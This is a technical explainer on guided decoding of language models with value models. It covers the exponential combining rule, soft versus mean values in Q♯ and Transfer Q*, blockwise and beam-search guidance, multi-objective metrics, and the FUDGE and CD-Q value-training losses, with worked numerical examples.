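# Guided decoding with value models, and the fit between the guidance model and the base model

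## What guided decoding does and what it needs

Guided decoding steers a language model, called the base model, as it generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The base model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. A second model, called the guidance model, scores the candidates against a goal, such as politeness or a correct final answer, and those scores shift the probabilities before the system picks a token.

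*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines guidance as any function that takes the base model's next-token probabilities and a control condition and returns adjusted probabilities. This definition includes hand-written rules. Value models, which estimate how well an unfinished response is likely to turn out, are a more demanding kind of guidance.

### From a prefix to the next token

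The text in front of the model at any moment, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists, is the prefix. The network turns the prefix into one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. A function called softmax makes probabilities of them by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

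Suppose the prefix is "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three entries, "good", "fine" and "awful", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so slight shifts at each step can lead to a very different text after a few hundred steps.

A decoding rule then turns the probabilities into a choice. Greedy search always takes the likeliest token, here "good". Beam search keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability, which according to Wang and colleagues suits translation and summarisation better than open-ended writing. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise "good" to 0.87. Top-k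 sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach p, so a p of 0.9 would remove "awful" from the example. The order of these steps matters in a guided system. If the goal is a harsh review, truncating first would remove "awful" before the guidance model could score it.

### Reward, value and process reward

The reward is a number that rates how good a finished response is. It usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it agreed with the human choice on 71 percent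 of held-out pairs. Two open-source reward models for the same qualities, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used in *Merge and Guide*, reached 73 and 74 percent. A system guided by one of these models therefore steers towards an estimate that disagrees with the human labels more than a quarter of the time.

A reward arrives too late to choose the fifth word of a response. Mudgal and colleagues make this explicit by giving every token a reward of zero until the end-of-text marker, where the whole reward falls due. What guided decoding needs is the value of a prefix, the reward to expect on average if writing continues from there:

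V(prefix) = expected reward of the finished response, when the base model writes the rest

The value of a partial response is defined relative to the model that will finish it. The same half-written proof has a higher value if a strong model will finish it than if a weak one will.

A process reward is a score for a completed reasoning step. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) distinguish this score, which measures whether the steps so far are correct, from a value, which predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

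The scores can differ widely in the Game of 24, one of the test tasks, where the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the unfinished response is "First subtract 3 from 4, which gives 1, and then". Its process reward is perfect because 4 − 3 is 1. Its value is zero because the remaining numbers, 1, 1 and 2, can make 4 at most, so no continuation can succeed. It has no reward yet because the response is incomplete. A reward model would still return a number, but there is little reason to trust it because the model was trained on complete responses. If the response had begun "First multiply 3 by 4, which gives 12", the process reward would be the same but the value would be much higher, since 12 × 2 × 1 = 24. If the base model found this ending in six attempts out of ten, the value would be 0.6.

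On this game, Yu and colleagues report a success rate of 11 percent for their 7-billion-parameter model under greedy search and 11.7 percent for a majority vote over 100 attempts. With a value model choosing among 20 candidates at each step, the rate rose to 78.7 percent. Forward-looking scores are useful in this game because one legal step can make a solution impossible. Ordinary prose is more forgiving, but it has no clear steps to score. For that reason, Xie and colleagues regard process rewards as suited mainly to mathematics and code, and choose value models for general text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 review, observes that in practice inference-time methods often apply whole-response rewards token by token, a mismatch that some researchers have tried to remove by training reward models on partial text.

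### KL divergence and the reference model

Strong enough guidance can push a model into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual measure of how far the steered probabilities have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single token it is

KL(steered ‖ original) = sum over tokens of steered probability × log(steered probability / original probability)

The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed. In the film example, moving the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 gives a divergence of about 0.04. Raising "awful" to 0.90 and leaving 0.05 for each of the others gives about 1.86. Reversing the base model's preference therefore produces a much larger divergence than strengthening it. The divergence adds up over a whole response. Mudgal and colleagues compared only models with totals below 10, because beyond that the steered models showed significant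 signs of overfitting to the reward.

A reference model is the untuned model that a tuned model was trained from, and it is the baseline for measuring how much the tuned model has changed. In guided decoding, the steered output is often compared with the frozen base model, and some papers use one symbol for both the base model and the reference model. The two can be different networks. A guidance score can come from a separate pair of language models, one tuned and one untuned, in which case the reference model is the untuned one.

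### Between fine-tuning and best-of-N

Fine-tuning continues a model's training until the desired behaviour is in the weights. Its main attraction is that the finished model runs at its normal speed. However, the developer needs access to the weights and hardware that can train the full model. The training run also fixes the balance between objectives, so changing that balance with the standard methods requires another run.

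Best-of-N samples N complete responses from the base model, without changing its weights, and returns the one a reward model scores highest. Because the reward model scores only complete responses, no value model is needed, but the user has to wait for every candidate to finish. The method also stays close to the base model, with a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for four samples and 2.93 for fifty. Moving further from the base model quickly requires many more samples, with about a thousand needed for a bound of 5.9. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small auxiliary model to draft candidates for a softened version of best-of-N and reports latency reductions of up to 28 percent. The result still depends on the base model producing a good candidate, a limit that *Gradient-Guided Reward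 Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) attributes to sampling methods in general.

Guided decoding intervenes before a response is complete, so a response that is going wrong need not be generated to the end. Someone must first train or obtain the guidance model. Xie and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter value models to predict a reward directly, which took an average of 22 GPU hours per model. The guidance model must then run alongside the base model at every token. By their formula for computation, one guidance model as large as the base model roughly doubles the total, and three of them, one per objective, roughly quadruple it.

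The blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues falls between token-by-token guidance and best-of-N. The base model writes several short continuations, a value model picks the best, and the base model continues from there. When the goal was longer replies, this method with six candidates per block matched best-of-N with fifty. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token guidance improved little on the baselines and blockwise selection improved on them substantially, but neither matched best-of-N. Best-of-N is therefore the first method to try when there is a single fixed objective and the user can wait.

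Guidance is attractive when the objective keeps changing. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer. They added a length penalty during decoding, which kept replies shorter without retraining any model, though quality fell somewhat. Guidance also suits products whose users want different things. Xie and colleagues give the example of Bing's assistant, which offered "More Accurate", "More Balanced" and "More Creative" versions. Guidance can replace these three fixed settings with a continuous range.

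In other cases, a team cannot retrain the base model. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a common situation in which a team can tune a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters but not one of 70 billion, so it tunes the small one and uses it to guide the large one. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) adds the case where the weights are frozen or inaccessible. Token-level guidance still requires the base model's next-token probabilities, so an interface that returns only finished text is not enough. It also requires a base model whose likely tokens include some worth promoting, which is the compatibility problem.

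### Early history, 2019 to 2021

The method was developed on models that are now very small, so the figures from that period are of historical interest only. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), steered a frozen GPT-2 of 345 million parameters with tiny attribute classifiers or a list of topic words. At each token, PPLM shifted the model's internal activations to make the attribute more likely, with a KL term to keep the text fluent. *GeDi* (2020) instead used a second language model that generates text of a given class, trained partly as a classifier so that it could also score another model's candidate tokens. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a predictor to estimate from a prefix how likely the finished text was to have an attribute such as formality, then multiplied that estimate into the base model's probabilities for its 200 most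 likely tokens. FUDGE needed only the base model's logits, and the same predictor could be used with another base model that had the same tokenization. In a test on completing Shakespeare's couplets, FUDGE met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM. *DExperts* (2021) raised the probability of tokens that were likely under an "expert" model and unlikely under an "anti-expert". It took two to three times as long as the base model alone, but both it and GeDi were about a hundred times faster than PPLM.

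### Measuring several objectives at once

Objectives often conflict. Xie and colleagues point out that a complete answer to a question tends to include something irrelevant, while a strictly relevant one may leave something out. A user states a position on such a conflict through preference weights, written μ, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one. The usual target is the weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose a system runs at three settings and produces these invented average rewards:

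| Setting | Weights (helpfulness, humour) | Rewards (helpfulness, humour) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.2 | 4, 1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 |
| C | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 4 |

None of the three results beats another on both objectives, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of results that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Each setting also has the highest weighted sum at its own weights. At A's weights, for example, A scores 3.4, B 3.0 and C 1.6. But weighted sums can miss part of a front. If B had scored (2, 2), it would still be on the front, but A or C would beat it at every choice of weights.

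Hypervolume measures the size of the region a front covers. With two objectives, it is the area that rectangles drawn from a fixed reference point to each result cover together. The results in the table have a hypervolume of 11 when the reference point is (0, 0). Moving that point to (−1, −1) raises the hypervolume to 20 even though the outputs are the same, so hypervolumes are comparable only within one task and with one reference point.

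The controllability score measures how reliably a higher weight on an objective leads to a higher reward on it. A pair of settings counts as correct only if, on each objective, the setting with the higher weight also earned the higher reward. The score is the share of all pairs that are correct, which is 1 for the settings in the table. If C scored (2, 2) instead, B would beat it on both objectives, so C would drop off the front and the hypervolume would fall to 10. The controllability score would fall to two thirds, because C puts more weight on humour than B but would earn a lower humour reward.

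A method can score high on hypervolume and low on controllability, or the reverse. If the results of A and C were exchanged, so that users who want jokes got sober advice, the hypervolume would still be 11 but controllability would drop to zero. Three results close together at (1.1, 0.9), (1, 1) and (0.9, 1.1) would have a perfect controllability score of 1 but a hypervolume of only 1.18. The two measures also ranked methods differently in a test by Xie and colleagues of the trade-off between the faithfulness of summaries and their general quality. A method that writes the preference weights into the prompt had a higher hypervolume than their own method for merging models (2.647 against 2.563) but a lower controllability score (0.836 against 0.964).

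## Combining the base model's probabilities with a value score

Guided decoding usually combines the base model's probabilities with a value model's scores by multiplying each token's probability by an exponential of its score. This rule is derived from a trade-off between increasing value and staying close to the base model, and the derivation also shows the rule's limitations.

### Deriving the exponential rule

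Mudgal and colleagues set up the trade-off for a single step. Suppose the system draws the next token from some new set of probabilities q instead of the base model's probabilities p. The expected value gain is the average value of the extended prefix under q minus the average under p, so the base model itself has a gain of zero. The cost is the KL divergence of q from p. The best q is the one that maximises

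γ × expected value gain − KL(q ‖ p)

where γ is the guidance strength. A γ of 2 means that one unit of value is worth two units of divergence. At zero, value counts for nothing and the best choice is to leave the base model alone.

Both terms are averages over q, so they merge into one sum. With V(t) for the value after token t,

objective = sum over tokens of q(t) × log( p(t) × exp(γV(t)) / q(t) ) − γ × V(prefix)

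Now define a distribution p* by multiplying every base probability by exp(γV(t)) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one. Substituting p* gives

objective = log Z − γ × V(prefix) − KL(q ‖ p*)

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at q = p*. The combining rule is therefore

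new probability of a token = base probability × exp(γ × value) / Z

Here is the rule at work on three tokens, with invented probabilities and values:

| Token | Base probability | Value | Probability at γ = 2 | Probability at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

At γ = 2, token A gets a weight of 0.6 × exp(0.4), or 0.895. The weights of B and C are 0.815 and 0.605, and dividing each weight by the total of 2.316 gives the probabilities in the table. The expected value rises from 0.36 under the base model to 0.49, at a KL divergence of 0.14. Raising γ to 5 increases the expected value to 0.72 and the divergence to 0.93. This second step adds less than twice as much expected value as the first, but almost six times as much divergence.

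The rule adds γ × value to each token's logit. Adding the same constant to every value has no effect, because the constant cancels out in Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling γ, so a γ tuned for one reward model will be wrong for another with a wider range. Because the rule multiplies the base model's probabilities, a token with almost no probability under the base model needs a very large value advantage to be chosen.

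The derivation assumes that the system samples from the new probabilities. Xie and colleagues use the same formula but always take the most likely token, so the choice changes only when the guidance strength γ crosses a threshold. In the example, greedy selection returns A for γ up to about 2.3, B from there to about 2.75, and C above that. A small increase in γ can therefore change the token at one position and have no effect at another.

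### Mean value against soft value

The rule is optimal for choosing a single token, but its value score is calculated as if the base model will finish the response without guidance. In a guided system, the guidance continues at every later token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective used to fine-tune models on human preferences.

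The whole-response version maximises γ × expected reward minus the KL divergence between complete responses. The same algebra applies, with responses in place of tokens, and the best distribution gives each response a probability proportional to

base probability of the response × exp(γ × reward)

To write such a response one token at a time, the system needs the total weight of all the responses that a given token could lead to. That total is proportional to the token's base probability times the average of exp(γ × reward) over the base model's completions. Taking a logarithm turns this average back into a score on the same scale as the reward:

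soft value = (1/γ) × log( average of exp(γ × reward) )

The combining rule has the same form when the soft value replaces the mean value. The mean value averages the rewards and then exponentiates, while the soft value exponentiates each reward before averaging, which gives the completions with the highest rewards far more weight.

Take a choice between two branches at γ = 5. The safe branch always ends in a reward of 0.5. The risky branch ends in a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise in zero. Their mean values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the mean-value rule favours the safe branch. Their soft values are 0.5 and about 0.76. If the base model takes each branch half the time, and guidance also acts on the later choice inside the risky branch, the two rules lead to these results:

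| | Mean-value rule | Soft-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the risky branch | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Expected reward | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence over the whole response | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| γ × reward − KL divergence | 2.74 | 3.36 |

The soft value of 0.76 is the expected reward of a guided continuation minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Once the response is on the risky branch, guidance at γ = 5 raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.98. This shift has a KL divergence of 1.11, which divided by γ gives a penalty of 0.22 units of reward. Subtracting that from the expected reward of 0.98 gives 0.76.

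How much the distinction matters depends on the guidance strength and on how much the outcomes vary. For small γ, the soft value is approximately the mean plus γ/2 times the variance of the reward. At γ = 1, the risky branch has a soft value of 0.42, so both rules favour the safe branch. As γ grows, the soft value approaches the best reward the base model could reach. If every completion of a prefix earns about the same reward, the soft value stays close to the mean at moderate strengths.

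Even a perfectly accurate mean-value model would make this mistake, so poor training is not the cause. Some early systems avoided it, although their papers did not name it. For example, FUDGE multiplies the base model's probabilities by an attribute's estimated probability. This is exactly the soft-value rule at γ = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the finished text has the attribute.

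### Learning the distribution of rewards: Q♯

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Q♯* that the mean-value rule can fail however strong the guidance is. Their example is a small tree whose left branch always gives a reward of 0.1 and whose right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the mean rewards are 0.1 and 0.05. As the guidance strength γ increases, the mean-value rule converges to always choosing the left branch and earning 0.1, while the soft-value rule converges to always choosing the right branch and finding the reward of 1.

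They also claim that the soft-value rule stays closer to the base model in this example, but their divergence figure covers only the choice between left and right. Selecting the rewarded path on the right adds ln 20, or about 3.0. With that included, the soft-value rule has the lower total divergence only if the base model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

Their method, Q♯, trains a model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards under the base model and computes the soft value from that distribution. The distribution does not depend on γ, so one trained network serves every guidance strength. (Zhou and colleagues write η for 1/γ, so a larger η means weaker guidance.) When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the distribution reduces to a single number, the probability p of a correct answer. Each token's base probability is then multiplied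 by

1 − p + p × exp(γ)

The mean value in this case is also p, so a developer who already has a mean-value model for a right-or-wrong task can switch to the soft-value rule by changing only the decoding formula. For a graded reward, such as a helpfulness score, the developer needs a model that predicts a histogram of rewards.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, using a value model of 1 billion parameters to guide base models of 8 billion. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems and MATH contains harder competition problems. The accuracy is for one sampled answer per problem:

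| Test and base model | Unguided accuracy | Mean-value accuracy | Q♯ accuracy | Mean-value KL | Q♯ KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the mean-value rule, and the soft value may not account for all of that gain. Q♯ also uses a different training loss and collects extra data from the guided model, and in separate tests each of these differences changed accuracy by about one or two points. The difference in KL divergence is much larger, with Q♯ cutting it by at least half in every row. When Zhou and colleagues raised the guidance strength on GSM8K, the mean-value rule's divergence grew quickly and its accuracy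 fell below the unguided model's, while Q♯ remained stable.

The formula suggests why. With right-or-wrong rewards, a token with a higher p also has a higher soft value, so both rules rank the tokens in the same order. They differ in how strongly they favour the better token. Suppose γ = 10, the strength Zhou and colleagues used for Q♯, and one token has a 60 percent chance of leading to a correct answer while another has a 50 percent chance. The mean-value rule multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by 2.7, and the soft-value rule multiplies them by only 1.2. If the chances are instead 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the mean-value rule multiplies the odds by 1.1 and the soft-value rule by 9.6. The soft-value rule therefore changes the odds little between two good tokens, but a lot when one of them is close to hopeless. This makes it depend on accurate estimates of small probabilities,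 which are difficult to learn from a limited number of samples.

In a path-finding task on artificial graphs, guidance with mean values did about as well as Q♯, and both corrected a shortcut that the base model had learned in training. The mean-value rule is evidently adequate for some problems. Drawing more samples is a simpler alternative to guidance. On GSM8K, a majority vote over eight unguided answers from Llama 3 was right 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for a single answer guided by Q♯. However, the vote requires eight responses and works only when answers can be matched and counted. Combining the vote with Q♯ raised accuracy to 88.1 percent.

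All the mathematics tests use a reward that is easy to verify. With a learned reward model, some of the highest scores are errors. The soft value gives extra weight to rare high rewards, including the mistaken ones, so the advantage of Q♯ on mathematics may not carry over to helpfulness or style.

### Borrowing an aligned model: Transfer Q*

Another way to account for later guidance is to let an already tuned model finish the response. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, argue that Mudgal and colleagues use the wrong model, the untuned base model, to estimate the value of a prefix. *Transfer Q* instead uses a public model already fine-tuned towards the same reward, for example by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses.

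At each step, the tuned model proposes ten candidate tokens and generates a full response from each. A reward model scores the ten responses, and the method uses these scores in the exponential rule. If the tuned model was trained for a different reward, the method reweights the scores to correct for the difference.

In the two-branch example, a model tuned at the matching strength would succeed on the risky branch 98 percent of the time, so the method would score that branch at about 0.98. This is higher than the soft value of 0.76 because it leaves out the penalty for diverging from the base model. Chakraborty and colleagues measure their method against the highest reward any model could achieve without that penalty, so they aim for a different optimum from Zhou and colleagues.

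Two features limit its use as a way of steering a frozen model. In the published formula, the probabilities that the scores adjust also come from the tuned model, so the method improves on a tuned model that must already be good. It also takes a lot of computation, since generating ten completions at every step of a 200-token reply would require roughly 200,000 tokens.

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses to 300 prompts in each of three settings. Their method won or tied against Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding in 65 to 67 percent of comparisons. Counting ties with wins makes the margin look larger than it is, since two identical methods would score 100 percent. The baseline was also weak. The original code was unavailable, so the comparison used an approximation without the trained value module that controlled decoding relies on. The results support using a tuned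 model to look ahead, but they are poor evidence of how much this improves on a properly trained value model.

The theoretical guarantee is also loose. It caps the total KL divergence from the untuned model at (1/β + T/α) times the maximum reward, where T is the number of tokens, β is the penalty used in tuning and α is 1/γ. With the reported α of 1 and a 200-token reply, the cap is over 200 times the maximum reward, and the text would probably become unusable at a much lower divergence.

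### Choosing between tokens and blocks

A value model can also be used less often, as in blockwise guidance, where it selects the best of several short continuations, or blocks. This method has no γ. The strength of the guidance depends instead on K, the number of candidates per block, and M, the block length in tokens. When a block is as long as the whole response, the method becomes best-of-N.

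In blockwise guidance, the value model runs once per candidate block instead of once per token, and it needs only the text of each candidate. Token-level guidance has to match scores to the base model's vocabulary, which is why Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, restricted one set of experiments to the GPT-2 family. Blockwise guidance generates about as much text as best-of-N with the same number of candidates, but the user sees the first words after M tokens instead of after the full responses are finished.

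Longer blocks also reduce the harm from using mean values. In the example with safe and risky branches, assume the system draws six candidates per block. If a block ends just after the branch, before the outcome is known, the value model scores safe candidates at 0.5 and risky ones at 0.3. The system takes the safe branch unless all six candidates are risky, and its expected reward is 0.51. If the block is long enough to include the outcome, the scores reflect which risky candidates succeeded. There is a 62 percent chance that at least one did, and the expected reward rises to 0.81. The value model is the same in both cases, and the reward rises because the system chooses between candidates after their outcomes are known.

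Mudgal and colleagues tested token-level and blockwise guidance with a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, as both the base model and the starting point for the value model. They first tried to make replies to Reddit conversations longer, using the logarithm of the reply's length as the reward. They chose length because it can be measured exactly, so a method can't score well by exploiting errors in a reward model. Token-level guidance gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than fine-tuning with DPO. Blockwise guidance did better still, and matched best-of-50 with six candidates per block.

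That result is probably close to a best case, since the length of a reply is easy to estimate while it is being written. It also depended on the quality of the value model. One of the two training methods gave noisier length predictions, which worked well enough for token-level guidance but poorly for blocks. This is likely because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

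For the harder goals of helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues measured how often guided replies beat the base model's own, using a larger model, PaLM 2-L, as the judge. Guiding by blocks again worked better than guiding by single tokens, but both fell short of best-of-N, probably because the value models were less accurate than the reward model they had learned from. The value models gave the higher score to the reply humans preferred in about 63 percent of held-out pairs of complete replies, compared with 71 percent for the reward model, which best-of-N uses directly. Blockwise guidance also fell short of best-of-N on summaries of Reddit posts, though it beat a fine-tuned model.

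In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, smaller blocks gave worse results at the same KL divergence. The largest blocks had 32 tokens, because longer ones would have had no efficiency advantage over best-of-N. The two-branch example predicts that smaller blocks do worse, but the way Mudgal and colleagues calculated the divergence may exaggerate the pattern. For blockwise guidance, they multiplied the upper bound for best-of-N by the number of blocks instead of measuring the divergence.

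With six candidates, each block adds 0.96 to the bound. A reply of 128 tokens therefore has a bound of 3.8 with blocks of 32 tokens and 15.3 with blocks of 8. The true figure can be much lower when the blocks are short, because the candidates are often identical. If the base model gives one token a probability of 99 percent, choosing among six one-token candidates changes the distribution by at most 0.06 rather than 0.96. Some of the apparent disadvantage of small blocks may therefore come from the bound being too loose.

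Comparisons at equal compute are more useful to someone choosing a method. With 4, 8 or 16 candidates, blockwise guidance of the original base model produced a better trade-off on length than best-of-N applied to a DPO-tuned model, and the gap widened with more candidates. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues applied both methods to a DPO-tuned model with four candidates. The results were about equal, so the reason to choose blockwise guidance in that setting is the shorter wait.

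Tuning the model first can also reduce the number of candidates that guidance needs. Blockwise guidance with 8 candidates on a DPO-tuned model gave about the same result as 32 candidates on the untuned one, at a total divergence of about 5 in each case. For the tuned model, roughly half of that divergence came from the tuning.

### Beam search with a value model

Beam search keeps several continuations, whereas blockwise guidance keeps only one and so cannot return to a candidate that looked second best but would have turned out better. In Liu and colleagues' version, the system holds W partial responses, writes K continuations of L tokens from each, scores all W × K candidates and keeps the best W. With W = 1, this is blockwise guidance. With W and K both set to 4, as they were for the smaller models, the value model scores 16 candidates every five tokens.

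Token-level and block-level guidance can be combined. Liu and colleagues use an implicit value model to adjust the token probabilities within each block and an explicit one to rank the finished blocks, because they found that each type suits that task.

Xie and colleagues added beam search to their own system, which had used greedy token-level guidance until then. In the same test of faithfulness against general quality in summaries, they varied the beam width, an expansion factor that controls how much each beam branches, and the number of tokens between selections:

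| Beam width | Expansion factor | Tokens between selections | Hypervolume | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | – | – | 2.676 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.805 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.845 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2.796 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2.855 | 0.945 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 2.933 | 0.964 |

Every beam setting gave a higher hypervolume than greedy selection. Widening the beam from 2 to 4 helped most, while changing the interval between selections made little difference. The widest beam raised hypervolume by 9.6 percent and nearly doubled the inference time.

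Xie and colleagues also describe a loss of control, because every beam setting had a lower controllability score than greedy selection, but the evidence is thin. The scores are consistent with 11 preference settings, which form 55 pairs. A score of 0.982 would then mean that 54 pairs were in the right order, and 0.964 would mean 53. The widest beam misordered one more pair than greedy selection, and the worst beam settings misordered two more. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation in the average rewards of two neighbouring settings.

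The baseline is also uncertain. The table labels the greedy result of 2.676 as the full version of the method, but elsewhere in the paper that version scores 2.724, and 2.676 belongs to a variant that merges the guidance models in a simpler way. Against 2.724, the widest beam would improve hypervolume by 7.7 percent, which is still a clear gain, but it takes almost twice as long to generate each response.

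## Training an explicit value model

Every combining rule needs a value for each candidate token or block. This value can come from an explicit value model, which is a network trained to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. The five steps in building one are choosing a reward, collecting responses, labeling every prefix, training the network and checking its predictions.

### From a reward to labelled prefixes

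The value model can learn only what the reward measures. Xie and colleagues, for example, took their humour reward from a small classifier that separates jokes from other text. A value model trained on that reward predicts how closely the finished reply will resemble the jokes in the classifier's training data, whether or not a reader would find it funny.

A value depends on which model will finish the response, so the natural training set is a large sample of the base model's responses to realistic prompts, generated with the product's sampling settings. The sample needs both good and bad responses to the same prompt. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the value model can't learn which tokens help, although it still learns something about the prompt.

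The reward model scores each finished response once, and the simplest labelling method copies that score to every prefix of the response. A response of 100 tokens then yields 100 training examples. These take little compute to process, because a network that reads from left to right can output a prediction at every position in a single run. But they all share one reward, so they carry far less information than 100 separate responses would.

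Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the layer that outputs next-token scores with one that outputs values. Xie and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it for three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Their reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness used the much smaller GPT-2. Using a larger model for values is reasonable because predicting how good a response will be is harder than rating a complete one.

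### The FUDGE and CD-Q losses

Mudgal and colleagues compared two ways of training a value model. Both minimise the squared error between the predicted value and a target:

loss = ½ × sum over prefixes of (predicted value − target)²

The first method, which they adapted from FUDGE, uses the final reward as the target at every prefix. The second, CD-Q, uses the final reward only for the complete response. At every earlier prefix, it averages the value model's own current predictions for the next step:

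target = sum over next tokens of base probability × predicted value after that token

During each update, training treats this target as a fixed number and adjusts only the prediction.

Suppose the goal is politeness and the response to an offer is "No thank you", which has four tokens if the end-of-text marker counts as one. The reward model gives it 0.9. With invented predictions from a partly trained value model, the targets are:

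| Prefix | Current prediction | FUDGE target | CD-Q target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| No thank | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| No thank you | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| No thank you (end) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the CD-Q target in the first row, assume the base model continues "No" with "thank" half the time and "way" the other half. The value model currently predicts 0.7 for "No thank" and 0.2 for "No way", so the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. In the second row, the next token is "you" with probability 0.9 and "goodness" with probability 0.1. The predictions are 0.8 and 0.6, so the target is 0.78. In the third row, the response ends with probability 0.8 and continues with "very" with probability 0.2. The predictions are 0.8 and 0.9, so the target is 0.82.

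The FUDGE target for "No" looks too high, since half the replies that begin this way turn out rude, but other samples correct it. If "No way" scores 0.1, the responses that contain it give "No" a target of 0.1. Squared error is smallest at the average of the targets, so with enough samples the prediction settles near 0.5. Mudgal and colleagues proved that the FUDGE updates are correct on average when the base model wrote the responses. The targets are noisy because each comes from only one of many possible continuations of the prefix.

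CD-Q averages over next tokens directly, which removes some of that noise. However, its early targets are only as good as the model's current predictions, and information about the real reward enters at the end of the response and has to propagate back to earlier tokens. The total loss in the example is 0.155 for FUDGE and 0.010 for CD-Q, but the lower loss doesn't mean that CD-Q's predictions are more accurate, because a value model that predicted the same wrong number for every prefix would have no CD-Q error except at the final token.

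FUDGE's noisier predictions worked poorly for blocks in the test on reply length. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

The methods also differ in the data they can use. If "thank you" always followed "No" in a training set of customer-service scripts, FUDGE would learn a value of 0.9 for "No", which is correct for the people who wrote the scripts but too high for a base model that writes "No way" half the time. CD-Q can use these scripts because it weights its average by the base model's probabilities. However, it needs those probabilities during training, as well as a sensible prediction for "No way", which never appears in the scripts. Its correction for data from other writers therefore depends on how accurate the value model is on text it hasn't seen.

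The training data of Xie and colleagues may have this problem. They define value as the expected reward when the reference model continues the response, and they use FUDGE-type targets, but they describe the training as regression on "the preference data itself". For the assistant task, that dataset contains responses from other models. They first fine-tuned their language model on the preferred responses, which should narrow the gap. The rejected responses still come from other sources, so the learned values may not reflect how their base models would continue a response.

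### One score or a score for every token

A value model's final layer, or head, can output a single score for its input text. With this kind of head, comparing ten candidate tokens means appending each one to the prefix and running the model ten times. With a whole-vocabulary head, the model processes the prefix once and outputs a score for every possible next token.

The number of times the value model runs matters less if the model is small. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated that scoring ten candidates per token with DeBERTa-v3-large, which is about a twentieth the size of their 7-billion-parameter base model, added 47 percent to the base model's computation. They estimated that the same scorer added 430 percent when the base model was GPT-2 Large.

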